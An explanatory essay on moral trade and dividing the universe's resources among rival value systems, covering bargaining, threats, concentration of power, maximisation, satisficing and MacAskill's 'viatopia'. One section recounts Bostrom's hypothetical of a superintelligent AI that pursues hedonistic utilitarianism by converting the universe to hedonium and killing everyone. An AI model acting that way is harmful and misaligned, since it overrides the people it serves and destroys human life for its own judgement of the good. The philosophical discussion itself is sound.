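Ord calls this moral trade, which is trade that is possible because the parties' moral views differ. Even opponents can trade this way. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then values the two original gifts together the same as $500 to their own campaign, so the deal is worthwhile if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to that campaign.

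Moral trade suits consequentialists, who usually do not mind who brings about a good result. A deontologist can accept any deal that does not require her to break a rule. A virtue ethicist may doubt that Paul becomes more compassionate by eating lentils under a contract, but Aristotle thought that people acquire virtues by practising them, even if they begin for the wrong reasons.

The main obstacle is trust. Victoria can ask Paul whether he still avoids meat, but neither of them can be sure that he wouldn't have given it up anyway. Someone might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord points out that under most forms of consequentialism, people should break a deal when they could do more good by cheating and nobody could punish them or find out. A very powerful utilitarian is therefore a dangerous trading partner. Forethought suggests that advanced AI could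 make contracts impossible to break, which would help if the utilitarian signed one before becoming too powerful to bind.

### One galaxy for humanity

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined that people tell a superintelligent AI to do whatever is morally right, and that hedonistic utilitarianism turns out to be true. The AI might then convert the accessible universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and kill everyone in the process. Bostrom suggested keeping one galaxy, the Milky Way, for humans, other animals and their descendants. The AI could still convert about a hundred billion other galaxies, so a hedonistic utilitarian would count the loss as around one part in a hundred billion.

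Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objects that this fraction is irrelevant. The choice between the two plans affects only the Milky Way, since the other galaxies become hedonium either way. In his illustration, the choice might be between 10<sup>24</sup> thriving beings and 10<sup>45</sup> even happier ones. If hedonism is true, choosing the smaller number would be far worse than any wrong ever committed on Earth. He compares the appeal to fractions with excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He nevertheless shares Bostrom's preference for keeping the galaxy.

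A strict hedonist who already controls everything would agree with Haggstrom and set aside no preserve. Bostrom conceded that anyone who prefers the preserve does not always put morality first. His proposal is more convincing as a bargain. If humans have any real chance of preventing the conversion, a hedonist should give up one galaxy in exchange for their consent, because she loses almost nothing and becomes more likely to get the rest.

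People with nothing to offer and no power to obstruct her will not get a galaxy this way, because trade starts from what each party already has or could take. One reader of *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for* made a similar point about ordinary trade in a discussion of whether markets would produce a good future. An outcome can be efficient, in the sense that nobody can gain without someone else losing, even if it is wonderful for one person and miserable for eight billion.

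### Compatible and incompatible aims

Forethought describes a future in which most people have common-sense values and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians take every other galaxy. This works because the majority's theory is bounded, so one galaxy gives them nearly all the value they think possible. The utilitarians' theory is linear in resources, but if 20 billion galaxies are within reach, they still get more than 99.99999999 per cent of what they wanted.

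Two linear theories with different aims are much harder to reconcile. If a hedonist and a believer in endless worship have equal power, each can fill half the universe and score 0.5 on a scale where 1 is their own ideal world. Trading galaxies would not help, because both want as many as they can get. Half the universe is still far better for each than the other's ideal world, which would be a near-total loss. A group with a millionth of the resources would get only a millionth of what it hoped for.

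They could do better if they found what Forethought calls a hybrid good, something that serves both theories with the same resources. For example, if hedonists want bliss and other people want wisdom, they might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. The table shows when this is worth doing for two parties with equal shares:

| Parties | Best agreement | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense and total utilitarianism | One galaxy for the first, the rest for the second | Nearly 1 each |
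| Two linear theories, no hybrid good | Half the universe each | 0.5 each |
| Two linear theories, hybrid good 90% as valuable as each party's favourite | Hybrid good everywhere | 0.9 each |
| Two linear theories, hybrid good 40% as valuable as each party's favourite | Half the universe each | 0.5 each |

Forethought doubts that one use of matter will often serve two linear theories well. If each theory's best use is highly specific, a compromise will probably be much less efficient for both. Hedonium, for instance, has no memory or language, and wisdom seems to require both.

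People with similar views may gain less from trade than people with very different ones. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both value worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Claudia might agree on a monastery in a protected forest, but Annie and Bob have no similar compromise because each wants worship devoted only to their own god.

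People with conflicting linear aims can still gain by pooling resources if they also share a weaker aim and the group is large enough. Suppose that 2,000 people each value a unit of resources at 1 when they use it on their own project, and at 0.001 when anyone uses it to relieve suffering. None of them would give up a unit alone. But if all 2,000 agree to give one, each loses 1 from their own project and gains 2 from the relief of suffering. Contributors gain only if there are more than 1,000 of them, and the agreement needs some way to be enforced because each person would do best if everyone else contributed and they did not.

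### Wrongs in another person's share

A division lasts only if each party can tolerate what the others do with their shares. In 1555, the Peace of Augsburg allowed the princes of the Holy Roman Empire to choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for their territories, and let subjects who disagreed move away. Each side believed the other was endangering souls, but neither could win outright. The agreement left out Calvinists, and religious conflict helped start the Thirty Years' War in 1618.

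A rights theorist can accept hedonium in galaxies that were empty and unowned. But suppose a religious optimiser uses its galaxies to force people to worship. If the rights theorist regards rights as side constraints, she must not help, though her theory may not require her to invade to stop it. If she wants to minimise violations everywhere, she cannot ignore trillions of them just because they happen in someone else's galaxies.

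The same difficulty arises for:

- a believer who thinks that people in other galaxies will go to hell unless someone converts them;
- a person with a bounded theory who counts goods and bads separately, since a few miserable star systems anywhere could cancel out all the good in her own;
- an environmentalist who wants the whole universe to stay wild.

A strict negative utilitarian might object to the human galaxy but not to the hedonist's, because hedonium need not contain any suffering, whereas even a very happy human society will probably have some grief and pain.

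The parties could add conditions to their agreement, such as a ban on torture everywhere. A hedonist would lose almost nothing from that ban, because she has no use for suffering. But a ban on compulsory worship would deprive the religious optimiser of much of what she wanted, if she thinks unwilling praise still honours God. Forethought also warns that a majority could ban things that matter little to it but a lot to a minority, which would take away much of the benefit the minority gets from having a share.

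### Threats

Bargaining can also leave people worse off than if they had never met. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice says she will mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he does, she uses them for things he considers worthless. If he refuses and she carries out her threat, the animals suffer. Bob would consider either outcome worse than a world without Alice.

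Carrying out even a few threats could do great damage. Suppose people use 99 per cent of all resources as well as possible and 1 per cent to carry out the worst possible threats. If good and bad count equally, the world scores 99 − 1 = 98 out of 100. If each unit of bad counts 100 times as much as a unit of good, it scores 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than having nothing.

People who care strongly about suffering are especially easy to threaten, and they may be unwilling to make threats in return. Bargaining could therefore move resources from scrupulous people to ruthless ones, even if nobody carried out a threat. Laws against blackmail and extortion offer some protection, but threats are hard to define precisely. A man who starts eating meat so that vegetarians will pay him to stop is close to making a threat, although he does nothing illegal.

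### How many people should have power

Trade between moral views requires people with different views to have some power. MacAskill suggested a simple model of how the number of people with power affects the value of the future. In the model, most of these people care only about nearby resources. A few want to use distant galaxies in the best possible way, and a few others want to fill them with something worthless. These two small groups divide the distant galaxies in proportion to their numbers, because nobody else wants them. A colleague of MacAskill's added a fourth group, the destroyers, any one of whom would ruin everything.

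The table gives the average share of attainable value if one person in 10,000 would use the galaxies well, one in 10,000 would waste them, and each person's values are independent of everyone else's:

| People with power | No destroyers | One in a million is a destroyer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 million | 50% | 18% |
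| 10 million | 50% | 0.002% |

A single ruler picked at random will almost certainly waste the distant galaxies, but a group of ten thousand people will probably include someone who uses them well. Adding more people beyond that brings little benefit and makes it more likely that one of them is destructive.

Using several models of this kind, MacAskill's colleague put the best number at between 10,000 and a million, but thought the true figure was probably higher because the models left out other considerations. The inputs are little more than guesses. For example, the colleague put the proportion of people who would use the galaxies well anywhere from one in four to one in a million. The models also treat powerful people as a random sample of all living humans. A group of friends who seized power together would have much more similar values, so a hundred of them might add little more variety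 than one.

The result for small numbers does not depend on which linear theory is correct. A hedonist and a believer choosing between one random ruler and 10,000 should both prefer 10,000, because someone who supports their own theory would then be far more likely to be in power. They would disagree only if one of them expected to be the ruler.

### The case against maximising

In September 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, published an essay arguing that maximisation is perilous. Maximising one thing means putting everything else aside for it, and he thought this was a terrible idea for anyone who wasn't very sure they had chosen the right thing. He was writing about effective altruists, who disagree about what good is and cannot reliably define or measure it. He thought most of them stayed out of trouble because they acted more moderately than they wrote.

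Two months later, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said he was making money to give it away, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. After the collapse, Karnofsky said he would now write a less reassuring version of his essay. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord said that Bankman-Fried's parents had brought him up thinking about utilitarianism, but that he didn't know what had really motivated Bankman-Fried. The case is therefore weak evidence about how maximising affects people.

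A thought experiment by the philosopher Thomas Hurka shows a danger that remains even if the maximiser has the right theory. A button has a 51 per cent chance of doubling all the value in the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. Each press raises the expected value by 2 per cent, so someone who maximises it should keep pressing. After ten presses, the expected value is about 22 per cent higher than at the start, but the chance that anything still exists is only about 0.12 per cent. In a 2022 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Bankman-Fried defended repeatedly playing a similar game.

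The 80,000 Hours interview also covers what Ord calls the over-optimisation argument against fanaticism about any one goal. Simple arithmetic illustrates how the last steps towards a goal can be the most costly. Suppose that the best available worlds score *a* on one theory and *b* on another, where

$$a^2 + b^2 = 100^2$$

| Score on the first theory | Score on the second theory |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0 |
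| 99 | 14 |
| 95 | 31 |
| 90 | 44 |

An optimiser who stops at 99 out of 100 gives up 1 point and leaves the other theory's followers with 14 points instead of none. This benefit depends on the shape of the curve. If the two scores always added up to 100, the others would gain only 1 point. Giving up 1 per cent can also be a large loss in absolute terms, since a total hedonist with 20 billion galaxies would leave 200 million of them without bliss.

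### Good enough results and small steps

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. The philosopher Michael Slote defended a moral version of it in 1984. A satisficing hedonist who had made a billion galaxies blissful could leave the rest alone.

Satisficing allows an optimiser to stop once the world is good enough, but it gives her no reason to stop, and she may carry on because her ideal world is good enough too. Ben Bradley objected in 2006 that satisficing also allows people to make things worse for no reason. If 700 points are good enough and the world is heading for 900, a satisficer is allowed to reduce it to 750. A theory that protects other people from extreme optimisation needs to include a reason to stop, such as their rights or the chance that the optimiser is wrong.

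In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper favoured piecemeal engineering, which tackles a society's worst evils one at a time, over utopian engineering, which tries to rebuild the whole society according to a plan. He thought that people could agree more easily about hunger and disease than about the ideal society. Changing one institution at a time also lets reformers see what each change did and reverse it if necessary. If they change everything at once, they cannot tell which change caused which result. And rebuilding a whole society takes concentrated power, and those who hold it tend to silence the people who would report mistakes.

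Gerald Gaus made a related criticism in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He compared possible societies to points in a mountain range, where higher points are more just. People know the ground near them fairly well, but the highest peak may be far away, and they may have to go down before they can climb it. Anyone who insists on heading for that peak must therefore sometimes give up a clear improvement nearby for an ideal they know little about. A universe of hedonium differs from familiar societies about as much as anything people have proposed.

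A critic can reply that people who make only small improvements may get stuck where no small change helps, even though a much better outcome is possible. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for*, MacAskill sees many merits in piecemeal reform but doubts that it will be enough when AI far exceeds human ability. Many enormous problems may then arise at once, and people will need some way to decide which matter most. For example, they might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain time to prepare.

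### Keeping good futures open

MacAskill's alternative is "viatopia", a state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares people today to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who don't know where they should end up but can climb to higher ground and look around. Such a society would be rich, peaceful and unlikely to suffer a catastrophe. It would keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and let better arguments win over time.

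*How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying large-scale mining and settlement of space. Otherwise, a country with a temporary technological lead might seize resources in the solar system, gain perhaps a billion times the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun, and dominate everyone else permanently. MacAskill also proposes treaties that expire, so that nobody commits humanity to a mistake for ever, and measures to prevent an autocrat from using AI to entrench himself (Brobin, 2026, *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*).

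A reader asked MacAskill when this approach would recommend something that piecemeal reform would not. Delaying space settlement is one plausible answer. Unclaimed asteroids cause no urgent problems, so a piecemeal reformer might ignore them until it was too late.

Keeping options open favours some moral theories over others. MacAskill wants society to steer away from dystopias, but a believer and a hedonist will disagree about whether a universe of hedonium is one. A believer who thinks people are going to hell every day will also see little merit in a long public discussion about whether hell exists. Still, if neither is sure of winning, both have good reason to prefer such a discussion to a world in which the other has already won.

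### The costs of holding back

One objection to restraint is that any stopping point is arbitrary. Some effective altruists speak of a "train to crazy town", on which each step of utilitarian reasoning leads to a stranger conclusion and passengers want to get off at different stops. Cowen argued in a 1996 article that no tidy principle can tell them where. In simplified form, his argument is this:

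1. Take two options, one of which is better in every respect except the amount of welfare it contains.
2. Keep adding welfare to the worse option.
3. Either it eventually becomes the better option, in which case enough welfare can outweigh everything else.
4. Or it never does, in which case extra welfare must eventually count for almost nothing.

Someone with a linear theory accepts the third step, and someone with a bounded theory accepts the fourth. Anyone who dislikes both can deny that the two options are always comparable, much as Isaiah Berlin denied that all values share a common measure. They then have no formula for when to stop and must use their judgement. This is less damaging than it sounds because, as Bernard Williams observed, people can have good reason to draw a line somewhere even without a special reason to draw it in one exact place.

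Another objection is that the delay caused by restraint would forfeit an enormous number of possible lives. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and contains roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If computers could simulate human minds, the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> lives for each second of delay. If future people had to be biological, it would still be more than 10<sup>13</sup>.

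Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades in settling them loses only a tiny fraction of what they could support, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of a permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. A total utilitarian should therefore welcome a long period of restraint if it made a good outcome even slightly more likely.

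Delay is much worse on the view that morality is mainly about people who already exist. Advanced technology might allow some people now alive to live for an extremely long time, but only if it arrives before they die. Bostrom thought that someone with this view would have to weigh the risk of a disaster that kills everyone against the certainty that many people will die of old age during the delay. About 60 million people die every year, so nearly everyone who agreed to a century of careful reflection would die before it ended.

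Permanent restraint is a catastrophe on any linear theory that values happy lives. Bostrom counts a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential disaster, alongside extinction, and a comfortable society that never left the Earth would be an example. But an environmentalist who wants the galaxies left wild would consider settling them a catastrophe. Waiting does not resolve this disagreement, and no single policy for the whole universe could satisfy both sides. Giving each side half the galaxies would save both from near-total loss, if the environmentalist could tolerate settlement in the other half.
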